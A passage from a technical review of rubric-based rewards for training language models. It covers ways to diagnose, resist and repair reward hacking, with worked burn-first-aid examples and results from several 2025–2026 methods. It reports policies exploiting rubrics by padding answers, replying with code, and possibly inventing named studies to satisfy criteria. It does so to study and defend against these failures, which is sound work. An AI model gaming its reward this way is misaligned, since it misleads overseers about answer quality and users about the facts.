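These tests covered one small policy and one planted bias at a time, and most of the biases left visible phrases or layouts. Every planted bonus was also a fault in the grading, so the results don't show that an agent could find a missing criterion.

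### A diagnostic procedure

These studies suggest a procedure for a developer whose reward is rising but whose answers don't seem to be improving.

1. **Regrade with a stronger grader.** Collect answers to a few hundred prompts from the starting model, a checkpoint from the middle of training and the latest one. Keep the rubric the same. If the training grader's reward rises much more than the stronger grader's, the policy is probably exploiting grading errors. Grading some answers twice shows how much of the difference is noise.
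2. **Compare the answers without the rubric.** Use judges from at least two model families, and show each pair in both orders. If the stronger grader's rubric reward has risen but the judges prefer the earlier answers, suspect an omission or the scoring formula.
3. **Read the disagreements.** Have someone who knows the subject read the cases where the measures conflict most, and check each criterion before considering the answer as a whole.
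4. **Decide what to repair.** The right choice depends on what the reader finds.

In *APTER*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar process for the third step. Their experts first check whether the criterion suits the answer, and correct the grader's score only if it does. If it doesn't, they record a change to the rubric, or to the general criterion from which a model wrote the rubric. This keeps them from treating a flawed criterion as a grading error.

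| What the reader finds | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer doesn't do what a credited criterion requires | Grading error | Use a better grader, or split or reword the criterion |
| The verdicts are right, but the answer is worse in a way no criterion covers | Missing criterion | Add a criterion |
| A criterion covers the fault, but easy points elsewhere outweigh it | Scoring formula | Change how the verdicts combine |
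| A criterion rules out a good answer | Flawed criterion | Reword or remove it |
| The rubric-free judge preferred the worse answer | Judge's error | Leave the rubric alone |

If there are both grading errors and missing criteria, it makes sense to fix the grading first, because a weak grader will misapply new criteria too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a general criterion improved the policy, but the training grader often misapplied it. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that the grader had failed on this criterion, and overturned 52% of those verdicts.

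## Strengthening a rubric that will stay fixed

A developer who can't revise a rubric during training can still look for gaps beforehand, then make the remaining ones harder to exploit once training starts. Some methods can find qualities the rubric omits, while others only protect its existing criteria.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Sample answers help a model write better criteria, but ordinary samples aren't written to exploit a rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model write bad answers on purpose. Its method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model drafts from the prompt alone, then alternates between attacking and repairing it.

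In the attack, a model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the user in some important way. The model also describes the fault. The attack succeeds only if the grader gives the answer full marks and a judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, confirms that the fault is real and serious. In the repair, a model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this fault and similar ones. The change is accepted if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the new wording doesn't exclude good answers. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

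In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repair adds the missing check. In another, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without giving the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. The repair adds the correct definition to the criterion.

An attack on the burn rubric might add a sentence recommending egg white to an otherwise perfect answer. The answer would still score 1.00, because criterion 5 lists only ice, butter and toothpaste. A better criterion would penalise "ice or a home remedy such as butter, egg white or toothpaste". Penalising anything put on the burn would be too broad, because it would rule out covering the burn with cling film, which is standard first-aid advice.

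Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of paired answers.

| How a model made the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Repaired after describing possible faults, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Repaired after writing an answer with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Repaired after writing deliberately bad answers | 77.1% |

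The best competing method scored 74.0%. On JudgeBench, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the gain came mostly from better criteria rather than longer lists. The gain also depended on the model. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by only 0.9 with GLM-5.1, which already scored 85.4% without repairs.

The repaired rubrics also worked better in training, giving the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small policies. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, one policy's average score rose from 28.9 to 32.2 with the repaired rubrics and to 29.6 with the unrepaired ones. These results are only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the researchers didn't track whether answers got worse as the reward rose.

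RubricArmor can find a quality that no criterion mentions, because the judge considers the fault without seeing the rubric. However, the same model acts as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it doesn't recognise will probably survive. Some faults may also be specific to one bad answer. Tkachenko and colleagues warn the model about this in a similar step of Rubricon, so that it doesn't turn every complaint into a criterion.

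### Criteria that apply to every prompt

Adding the same few criteria to every rubric takes less work. Absence criteria are the obvious candidates, since they carried only 8.6% of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined. This worked for He and colleagues, whose two extra criteria stopped a policy from praising its own answers. But they had already seen that fault, and a grader can recognise self-praise without knowing the subject.

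Content errors are harder to catch with a general rule. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question requires a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't support any figure. The rubric gave 5 points out of 100 for using only the supplied evidence, but also 20 for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 and the honest one scored 36. The general criterion about evidence didn't help, because nothing in the rubric explained that missing evidence doesn't make the probability zero.

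Qin and colleagues also told the rubric-writing models to reward faithful use of evidence. On 45 hard tasks, the share of rubrics that an attacker could exploit fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded against reference rubrics that followed detailed notes on each task, but the comparison favours them because the checker used the same notes to decide which answers were dishonest. The rates also depend on the checker, since three checkers judging the same set of attacks gave success rates of 33%, 67% and 76%.

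Models that write rubrics can drift towards general criteria during their own training. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), reinforcement learning led a rubric-writing model to add criteria about general qualities and remove constraints specific to the prompt. On chat prompts, it consistently lost 46 of about 2,500 expert criteria and gained 31, a small net loss.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested general criteria by adding two to every rubric when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical prompts. One required every part of the answer to be necessary, and the other required every claim to be correct. In a separate run, they increased the weights of existing absence criteria. A judge that did not see the rubric then compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's.

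| Reward | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weighted sum | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Every sentence checked (FORK) | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The general criteria may have had little effect because each is marked pass or fail for the whole answer. A long answer nearly always contains a needless sentence or a mistake, and one is enough to fail it. If every answer in a group fails a criterion, that criterion doesn't affect the update. A policy that cuts nine of its ten needless sentences still fails and earns no extra reward.

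General criteria sometimes do better. The one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recovered more than a quarter of the lost score, perhaps because it didn't require every part of an answer to be necessary or correct, so some answers in a group could meet it.

FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, gives credit for each improvement by checking sentences separately:

> precision = sentences that are both necessary and correct ÷ all sentences
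>
> reward = 2 × precision × rubric score ÷ (precision + rubric score)

A sentence counts as necessary if it contributes enough to meeting the rubric's criteria, and sentences that repeat a point share the credit for it. Suppose the padded burn answer that scored 0.90 has 32 sentences, of which two are necessary and correct. Its precision is 2/32, or about 0.06, so its reward falls to 0.12. The one-sentence answer that scored 0.70 has a precision of 1 and a reward of 0.82.

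FORK can penalise a recommendation of egg white even if no criterion mentions it, provided the grader knows the advice is wrong. But it makes the omission of a merit from the rubric more harmful. The useful remark about carbon dioxide, which had no effect on the reward under the limewater rubric, would lower it under FORK because a sentence that serves no criterion counts as unnecessary.

The 68.0% also comes from a judge whose instructions stress conciseness and accuracy, which are close to what FORK rewards. With a different judge prompt, the figure was 84.8%, but Ryu and colleagues didn't repeat the test of general criteria with that prompt.

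### Dropping criteria at random

With a fixed rubric, the same trick earns a reward at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward less reliable by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each step, typically 30% or 50%, and calculating the usual weighted score from the rest. It always keeps at least three criteria, and it scores all answers in a group on the same ones so that their scores remain comparable. The grader still checks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

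Consider a rubric with ten criteria of equal weight, three of which an answer can meet by padding, for example with headings, a disclaimer and a closing summary. An answer that contains only padding scores 0.30 on the full rubric. If the program keeps five criteria at random, the possible rewards are:

| Padding criteria kept | Chance | Reward for padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 0.0 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 0.2 |
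| 2 | 41.7% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 8.3% | 0.6 |

The padded answer's average score is still 0.30, but dropout changes how reliably it beats other answers. Suppose the only other answer in the group has no padding and meets two of the remaining seven criteria. On the full rubric, the padded answer always wins, 0.30 to 0.20. With dropout, it wins 50% of the time, ties 30% and loses 20%. In a group of two, GRPO gives the winner an advantage of +1 and the loser −1, whatever the margin, and a tie gives both 0. The padded answer's average advantage therefore falls from 1.00 to 0.30.

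A wider lead holds up better under dropout. If the other answer met six of the seven remaining criteria, it would beat the padded answer on the full rubric. With dropout, it would still win 74% of the time and lose 8%, an average advantage of about 0.65. But dropout affects padding and substance equally. If an answer led by three useful criteria to two padded ones, its advantage would also fall to 0.30.

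Weights matter too. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability f, the lead of one answer over another, in points, has this variance:

> variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × (sum of the squared weights of the criteria on which the answers differ)

A lead of three points may come from one criterion worth 3 or three worth 1 each. At f = 0.5, both leads average 1.5 points, but the variance is 2.25 for the single criterion and 0.75 for the three. A loophole in one heavily weighted criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why dropout helps, not an established mechanism.

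They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub's rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the models' answers to separate questions from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives average scores from training steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
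| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion parameters, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion parameters, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion parameters, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never did worse than the full rubric in this table, but only one setting was run twice. That setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, which eliminated the gain. The science results are more convincing because dropout improved all six scores, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the largest medical policy's score to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

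Dropout slowed the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. The largest science policy peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped, well above the later averages. Stopping the full-rubric run near its peak, perhaps using the self-internalization gap to decide when, would have helped more than continuing with dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. In the ten-criterion example, at least one of the three padding criteria remains 92% of the time. "Block dropout" groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so a trick that satisfies all of them can lose its whole reward. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six settings. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the second pair of runs in the repeated setting, and in the first pair block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

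Neither version can reward a quality that no criterion covers, because both only select criteria from the original rubric. At best, dropout protects such a quality indirectly by slowing the spread of tricks that damage it.

### Program checks and graders that see less

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes grading harder to exploit by using a program wherever a criterion has a definite answer. The questions are about images, and many have a number, a label or a position as the answer. A language model extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. A language model still judges criteria that depend on meaning.

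The extracting model doesn't receive the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reporting what the answer contained. Neither model receives the image, because a model that could work out the solution itself might credit an answer that didn't give it. For criterion 2 of the burn rubric, the extracting model would report "20 minutes" and a program would check that this lies between 10 and 30. If an answer said only "for a while", the extracting model would have nothing to report.

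In one example, the question asks which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. The answer describes a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. A model judge gave it full credit, but the extractor found no name, so the program gave it zero.

Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers of four kinds. The table shows the three kinds that most often received undeserved credit, with the rate for each.

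| Grading method | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Unlimited access, including correct values | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |

On ordinary answers, every version was about 95% accurate, so a test without faulty answers would not have shown these differences. The precautions help only moderately. Even with all of them, the deceptive answers often got undeserved credit.

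The method also gives no reward to an answer that clearly fails an essential criterion, so extra details can't make up for the failure. Across 15 benchmarks, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training that checked only the final answer. A related problem is that the total reward can rise while the parts of the rubric diverge. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) addresses this by balancing those parts during training.

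Program checks don't rule out reward hacking. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) studies it in tasks where programs check whether an answer followed instructions. The paper's corrected training method won 1,065 and lost 222 of 1,500 comparisons with ordinary training that used such checks. For criteria that no program can check, a developer can require the grader to quote supporting text, as Wang and colleagues did when they regraded answers that claimed to be correct.

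These checks apply only to criteria the rubric already has. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric can become the bottleneck when the model that writes it leaves out visual evidence or reasoning steps. A program that checks whether a response gives the right cooling time for a burn will give the same credit even if the next sentence recommends putting egg white on the burn.

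## Revising criteria during training

A developer who can change the rubric during training can wait until the policy recommends egg white, then add a criterion against it. Experts couldn't revise criteria quickly enough for a large training set, so most published methods use language models instead.

Designers of a method for revising criteria during training must choose what evidence the new criteria come from, who writes them, how often they change and which old ones to remove. These choices affect one another. Criteria drawn from the current policy's answers go out of date as the policy changes, so they need frequent revision. Frequent revision makes the list long and expensive unless the method also removes criteria.

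The five methods described here revise criteria in different ways. OnlineRubrics (Rezaei and colleagues, October 2025) is the simplest. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) uses RLER (reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics) to train an agent that searches the web and writes reports. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's best answer with one from a stronger model. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both answers and criteria. RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, does this in alternating phases.

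| Method | Evidence for new criteria | Who writes them | When they change | What happens to old criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Pairs of answers from the current policy and an earlier one | o3-mini | At every update | The original rubric stays, and the additions start afresh |
| RLER | Eight answers to one prompt, with their search results | GPT-4.1 | At every update | The starting criteria stay, with at most five others |
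| CARE | The policy's highest-scoring answer and a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | At every update, for the prompt's next turn | The model can rewrite them |
| EvoRubric | Eight answers to one prompt | The policy | At every update | The original rubric stays, with at most ten others |
| RACE | Pairs of answers that the old rubric barely separated | The policy | In separate phases, when scores saturate | The model writes a whole new rubric each time |

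### OnlineRubrics step by step

OnlineRubrics begins with an ordinary rubric for each prompt and does the following at every update:

1. The current policy and a "control" policy each write answers to the prompt, and the program forms eight pairs. The control is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, reads each pair along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that no criterion covers, turns them into new criteria and gives each a positive weight.
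3. A model merges the new criteria that overlap, which usually leaves about eight.
4. The grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the current policy's answers on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Suppose all the current policy's answers to the burn prompt meet criteria 1 to 4 and score 1.00, but one also recommends egg white and the control answer paired with it doesn't. The model might then add the criterion "Avoids recommending home remedies such as egg white", with a weight of 4. The positive weights now total 14, so the answer with egg white scores 10/14 = 0.71 and the others still score 1.00. GRPO will make the bad advice less likely, which it couldn't do while all the answers were tied.

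The instructions for the second step tell the model to look for reward hacking and forbid it from using its own knowledge to add a criterion that neither answer suggests. This restriction keeps the criteria close to what the policy does but limits what they can cover.

In the OnlineRubrics algorithm that Rezaei and colleagues published, the list of added criteria is empty at the start of each step. Criteria therefore do not accumulate, although Li and colleagues criticise the method for this. The drawback is instead that the model has to find the same fault again the next time the prompt appears.

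One published example shows how much the additions can change a rubric. The prompt asks for an economical way to make a particular hydrocarbon from the chemical glyoxal, and for the hazards. People had written 20 criteria, with positive weights totalling 51. With the starting model as the control, OnlineRubrics added 13 more with a total weight of 43, so model-written criteria were worth nearly half the available points. Some of the additions look useful, such as a requirement not to switch languages halfway through. Others break the usual drafting rules. One repeats the human criterion about starting from glyoxal, and several combine three or four demands. One rewards a concise plan with only the necessary steps, while others reward reaction monitoring, purification, cost analysis and advice on scaling up.

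### More criteria or more timely ones

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts and, in separate runs, on 1,864 expert prompts in science and mathematics. The AlpacaEval columns below show results from the everyday runs. In AlpacaEval, a model judge compares answers to general instructions with a reference model's answers. The expert columns show results on held-out prompts, where the score is based on human-written criteria and the win rate comes from a judge that uses no rubric.

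| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Expert rubric score | Expert win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6 | 31.9% |
| Model-written, static | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1 | 46.4% |
| Human-written, static | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2 | 51.8% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 39.7 | 53.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 40.9 | 57.1% |
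| OnlineRubrics, starting model as control | 54.0% | 31.5% | 41.4 | 61.0% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as control | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5 | 56.5% |

Training with OnlineRubrics instead of static human rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0% and the expert rubric score from 39.2 to 41.5. Adjusting for length cuts the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer answers probably account for much of it. The expert rubric scores are also open to question, because the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, graded answers in both training and testing.

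The row for single answers is the most useful check on whether timing matters. The same model drew extra criteria from one answer at a time, but the starting model had written all of those answers, so the criteria couldn't reflect anything the policy had learned since. They still produced 1.7 of the 2.3 points gained on the expert rubric score. On that test, most of the benefit apparently came from having more criteria, regardless of when the answers behind them were written.

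On AlpacaEval, criteria from single answers produced only 1.7 of the 8.6 points. But OnlineRubrics uses both pairs and recent answers, and either could explain the difference. Rezaei and colleagues argue that models find it easier to identify new criteria by comparing two answers than by reading one. A run using pairs from only the starting model would have separated the two effects.

### Keeping the criteria that separate answers

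Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers before it writes. For most of the roughly 9,000 training prompts, a program ran a search beforehand and a model wrote starting criteria from the results. The search made the criteria more specific. When a model wrote criteria from memory, only 22% stated a fact that the answer should contain, and the rest named just a topic or a general quality. With search results, 56% stated such a fact.

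During training, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt. GPT-4.1 reads all eight together, along with the search results they drew on and the existing criteria, and proposes one to five new criteria. These can be positive, rewarding a strength or a newly discovered fact, or negative, penalising faults such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The grader applies the old and new criteria, and the training program updates the policy.

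The program then discards any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps at most five for the prompt's next turn. It always keeps the starting criteria.

This limit keeps grading affordable, but it can remove the wrong criteria. Suppose four of eight answers about treating a burn suggest covering it with cling film, and one recommends egg white. Scores on the cling-film criterion have a standard deviation of 0.50, and scores on the egg-white criterion have one of 0.33. If five criteria split the answers more evenly than the egg-white criterion, the program drops it, however harmful the advice is. The program also drops it once the policy has stopped recommending egg white, because all eight answers then score the same. If the advice returns, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again.

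Also, even with revision at every step, a given prompt's criteria came up for revision only about once every 280 steps, or about 14 times over 4,000 steps, because each step covered only 32 prompts.

To measure the effect of revision, Shao and colleagues compared RLER with training on the starting criteria alone. Over a run of 2,500 steps, RLER's average on three benchmarks was up to 2 points higher, and the gap widened as training went on, as one would expect if static criteria were falling behind. This gain is modest compared with the 11.7 points that reinforcement learning as a whole added to the final agent's average on four benchmarks. Writing the starting criteria from search results instead of memory also helped, adding 1.1 points in a shorter comparison of static criteria.

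In a small experiment described in an appendix, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single prompt, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The starting rubric had one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. They ran the training twice, once with evolving criteria and once without, and gave the model no search tools.

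Some of the answers contained Python code instead of a survey. In one, the code loaded a file of survey responses and calculated how similar they were, and the answer ended with the claim that the code created the survey. The static rubric did not penalise this. With evolving criteria, the model added a penalty for irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training continued.

The mechanism worked in this experiment, but the test was easy. The static rubric was deliberately poor, and Qwen models were already known to answer in code, so a rubric author who read a few dozen answers might have seen the problem before training. The experiment doesn't show whether evolving criteria would have beaten a static rubric with one extra line discouraging answers in code.

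### Comparing the policy with a stronger model

According to Li and colleagues, comparing a policy's answers with each other picks up too many incidental differences. CARE instead compares the policy's answers with an "anchor", a good answer to the same prompt, which GPT-4.1 writes before training with access to the rubric. Two other models checked 10,000 anchors, and the researchers built a training set of 9,000 from those that both accepted. People then checked 200 of these and approved 199.

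At each step, CARE takes the policy's highest-scoring answer, which is the one most likely to have exploited a loophole. A judge model compares it with the anchor and checks, for each criterion that the answer met, whether it did so in substance. If not, the judge either rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint that gives zero reward to any answer that breaks it. If the judge finds no loophole, it turns the most important difference in quality into a criterion. The difference can favour either answer, so the policy isn't limited to imitating the anchor.

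One prompt asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only a script, and the policy returned a Python program. The anchor was a commentator's script, which made the mistake easy to see. The judge added a constraint requiring a sports broadcast and ruling out programming scripts.

The revision first takes effect when the policy next sees the prompt, about 94 steps after the update that led to it. By then the policy may be exploiting a different loophole, or it may be exploiting the original one more often.

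In a 300-step run with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, CARE's win rate against the anchors kept rising and reached 47%, while the static rubric's win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Three further CARE runs each finished at 45%. CARE's win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had no role in training, rose from 16% to 69%. This is a better test, because a policy that learns from comparisons with GPT-4.1 might simply come to resemble it. CARE increased the time per training step by 41%.

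The same study also tested OnlineRubrics starting from model-written rubrics. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, and on Arena-Hard 2.0, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training method | InfoBench | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric | 83.3 | 5.3 |
| OnlineRubrics | 80.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 86.7 | 10.8 |

OnlineRubrics did better than the static rubric on one test and worse on the other. The researchers who ran these tests were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned OnlineRubrics as carefully as their own, but the result is still a reason not to assume that extra criteria always help.

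### One model for answers and criteria

In EvoRubric, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, reads them, and proposes four sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects any criterion that contains an error, demands something the task doesn't call for, or repeats another. A separate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, applies the rest to the eight answers. Each set of criteria then earns a reward of its own, which in outline is:

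> reward = agreement with the other sets + share of criteria that are valid + share that separate the answers − penalties for length and number

Agreement is the correlation between one set of criteria's scores for the eight answers and the average of the other sets' scores. Criteria so easy that every answer meets them receive little reward, because they don't separate the answers. This matters because the policy writes some of the criteria used to grade it.

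The method adds the set with the highest agreement to a memory of up to ten criteria for that prompt. It removes saturated criteria, and also the oldest ones when the memory is full. Guan and colleagues compared several ways of writing the new criteria, using Qwen3-8B as the policy and averaging three runs of each.

| Who wrote the new criteria | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (static rubric) | 38.9 |
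| A frozen copy of Qwen3-8B | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.3 |
| The policy, with no reward for writing criteria | 41.6 |
| The policy, with that reward (EvoRubric) | 45.1 |

Revising the criteria with a frozen model raised the average score across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science by only 0.3 points for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 0.02 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. EvoRubric raised it by 3.4 and 2.1 points, so the quality of the criteria evidently mattered more than revision itself.

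Human preferences were less decisive. On 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's answer on 21 and the frozen-writer version's on 14. Against the GPT-4.1 version, the count was 24 to 19. EvoRubric's answers were more concise and relevant, but often less complete.

RACE also uses one model, Qwen3-8B, for both jobs. While the model is learning to answer, the program looks for groups of eight answers with nearly equal scores. If the answers are close copies of one another, it ignores the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When high, nearly equal scores persist across batches, training switches to rubrics. The model writes new rubrics for the stored prompts, and each earns this reward:

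> reward = (stored winner's new score − stored loser's new score) ÷ (the old difference, or 0.05 if that is larger)

The program limits the result to between −1 and +1. When the rubric rewards stop improving, training returns to answers.

RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM, a similar method that switches every 50 steps. This result supports switching when scores saturate instead of on a fixed schedule. But the benchmarks test mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, mostly with checkable answers, so the scores are weak evidence about giving advice or writing reports.

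The reward is also poorly suited to repairing an omission, because it assumes the old rubric ranked the two answers correctly. Suppose the old rubric gave a padded answer about burns 0.82 and a concise one 0.80. A new rubric that gives them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum reward, +1, while one that corrects the order by giving them 0.60 and 0.90 earns −1. Training would therefore teach the model to write rubrics that favour padding more strongly. When the old scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as the winner, regardless of quality.

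These reversals may be uncommon in practice. RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 on RewardBench2, which tests whether a judge can recognise the best of several answers, compared with 46.0 for EvoLM's. This average improvement doesn't show what happens on prompts where the old rubric rewarded a fault.

### Faults that revision misses or creates

Comparing a policy's answers can reveal a fault only if some of them avoid it. If all eight burn answers recommend egg white, RLER discards any criterion against it, because every answer gets the same score on that criterion. OnlineRubrics might detect the advice if the control policy hasn't learned to give it, and CARE might if GPT-4.1 didn't recommend egg white in the anchor.

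Even when the answers differ, the model has to identify which one is worse. Li and colleagues checked how well CARE's judge did this with and without the anchor. Two stronger models both agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about loopholes when it had the anchor, but with only 65.3% when it didn't. People who checked a sample of 200 agreed with 99% of the decisions made with the anchor and 67% of those made without it.

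Poor detection can make revision harmful. A version of CARE that only repaired loopholes, without anchors, scored 77.4 on InfoBench, compared with 81.2 for the static rubric. The veto probably made this worse, since one mistaken constraint can reduce a good answer's reward to zero. EvoRubric has a similar limit because it uses a frozen copy of the starting model to check whether criteria are valid. As the policy learns more, the copy may reject sound criteria that the policy proposes, or accept mistaken ones because both models make the same error.

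Selecting criteria by how well they separate answers can also select trivial ones. If half the burn answers use bullet points, a criterion about bullet points has the highest possible standard deviation. Agreement between sets of criteria doesn't solve this, since four sets from one model can all reward bullet points. Proposition 1, the limit on how far omitted criteria can misdirect training, doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every criterion in the rubric is part of the true reward.

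Guan and colleagues tested selecting criteria by separation and agreement alone, without a validity check. Three annotators reviewed the final criteria for 20 medical prompts. Without the check, 75 of 192 criteria (39%) were invalid, including 30 that contradicted the facts and 10 that made unjustified demands about length. With it, 8 of 157 (5%) were invalid. The policy trained without the check scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, below the untrained model's 49.3. Its HealthBench score fell much less, from 45.1 to 43.1, so a developer who looked only at HealthBench might have missed most of the damage.

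After the first pass through the data, the annotators also found that 89% of the stored criteria were valid and covered something distinct that the original rubric didn't. By the fourth pass, this share had fallen to 75%. The policy may have had fewer new things left to identify, or it may have kept identifying the same kinds of thing.

A policy can exploit generated criteria just as it exploits the original ones. In one of CARE's examples, the prompt is about how music affects plant growth, and the rubric requires detailed examples and specific studies. The policy met this criterion with a general discussion, so the judge tightened it to require at least two named studies or experiments. This rules out a general discussion, but a policy can invent two studies, and a grader that can't look them up may give full credit.

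CARE's experiments may show this on a larger scale. One version added criteria for differences in quality but never repaired loopholes. Its win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then declined, a pattern similar to the static rubric's but later in training. Li and colleagues say this fits a build-up of flawed criteria, though they can't tell whether the flaws were in the original rubrics or the added ones. The full method, which also repaired loopholes, was still improving at step 300, but it is unknown whether it would have kept improving for thousands of steps.

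### The human work that remains

OnlineRubrics still relies on people to write rubrics. It started from about 49,000 human-written criteria for 3,364 training prompts. At 20 minutes per criterion, the low end of ProfBench's range, those would take more than 16,000 hours to write. Static human-written rubrics also beat static model-written ones on seven of Rezaei and colleagues' nine measures.

EvoRubric's results suggest that the starting rubric may matter less if it is revised well. With static rubrics, expert-written criteria led to a HealthBench score of 41.8, compared with 38.9 for model-written criteria. With EvoRubric, the scores were 44.6 and 45.1 respectively, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. This is one comparison on one benchmark, but it suggests that experts could spend less time on first drafts and more on checking what the models add.

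Checking every addition would still be a large job. If a method writes eight new criteria per prompt, one pass through the 32,325 prompts in the earlier cost estimate adds about 259,000 criteria. Reviewing them at an assumed one minute each would take about 4,300 hours and cost about $430,000 at $100 an hour. This review would take about 2% of the time experts would need to revise every rubric themselves at seven hours each, but it would have to be repeated after every pass.

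Sampling takes far less labour. Reviewing 300 random criteria would take about five hours and would easily show whether the share of invalid ones was closer to EvoRubric's 5% or to the 39% it had without its validity check. A developer could repeat this several times during a run and separately review criteria that carry a veto or a large weight, where mistakes do the most harm.

People who know the subject still have to read some of the policy's latest answers, preferably before they look at the rubric, because reviewing the criteria can't reveal a fault that none of them mentions. In the burn example, if neither the policy nor the model that writes the criteria has learned that egg white is bad advice, a human reader has to spot the error.

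## Testing whether a revision improved the rubric

When a developer changes the criteria during training, the scale of the reward changes too. If the reward then rises, the policy may have improved or the new rubric may be easier.

Suppose an early checkpoint answers the burn prompt by recommending cool running water for 20 minutes. A later checkpoint adds advice about rings and numbness, but buries it in a long list of rare complications. The old rubric has 10 points and doesn't mention padding. The revised rubric adds 5 points for leaving out irrelevant material.

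| | Old rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 7/10 = 0.70 | 12/15 = 0.80 |
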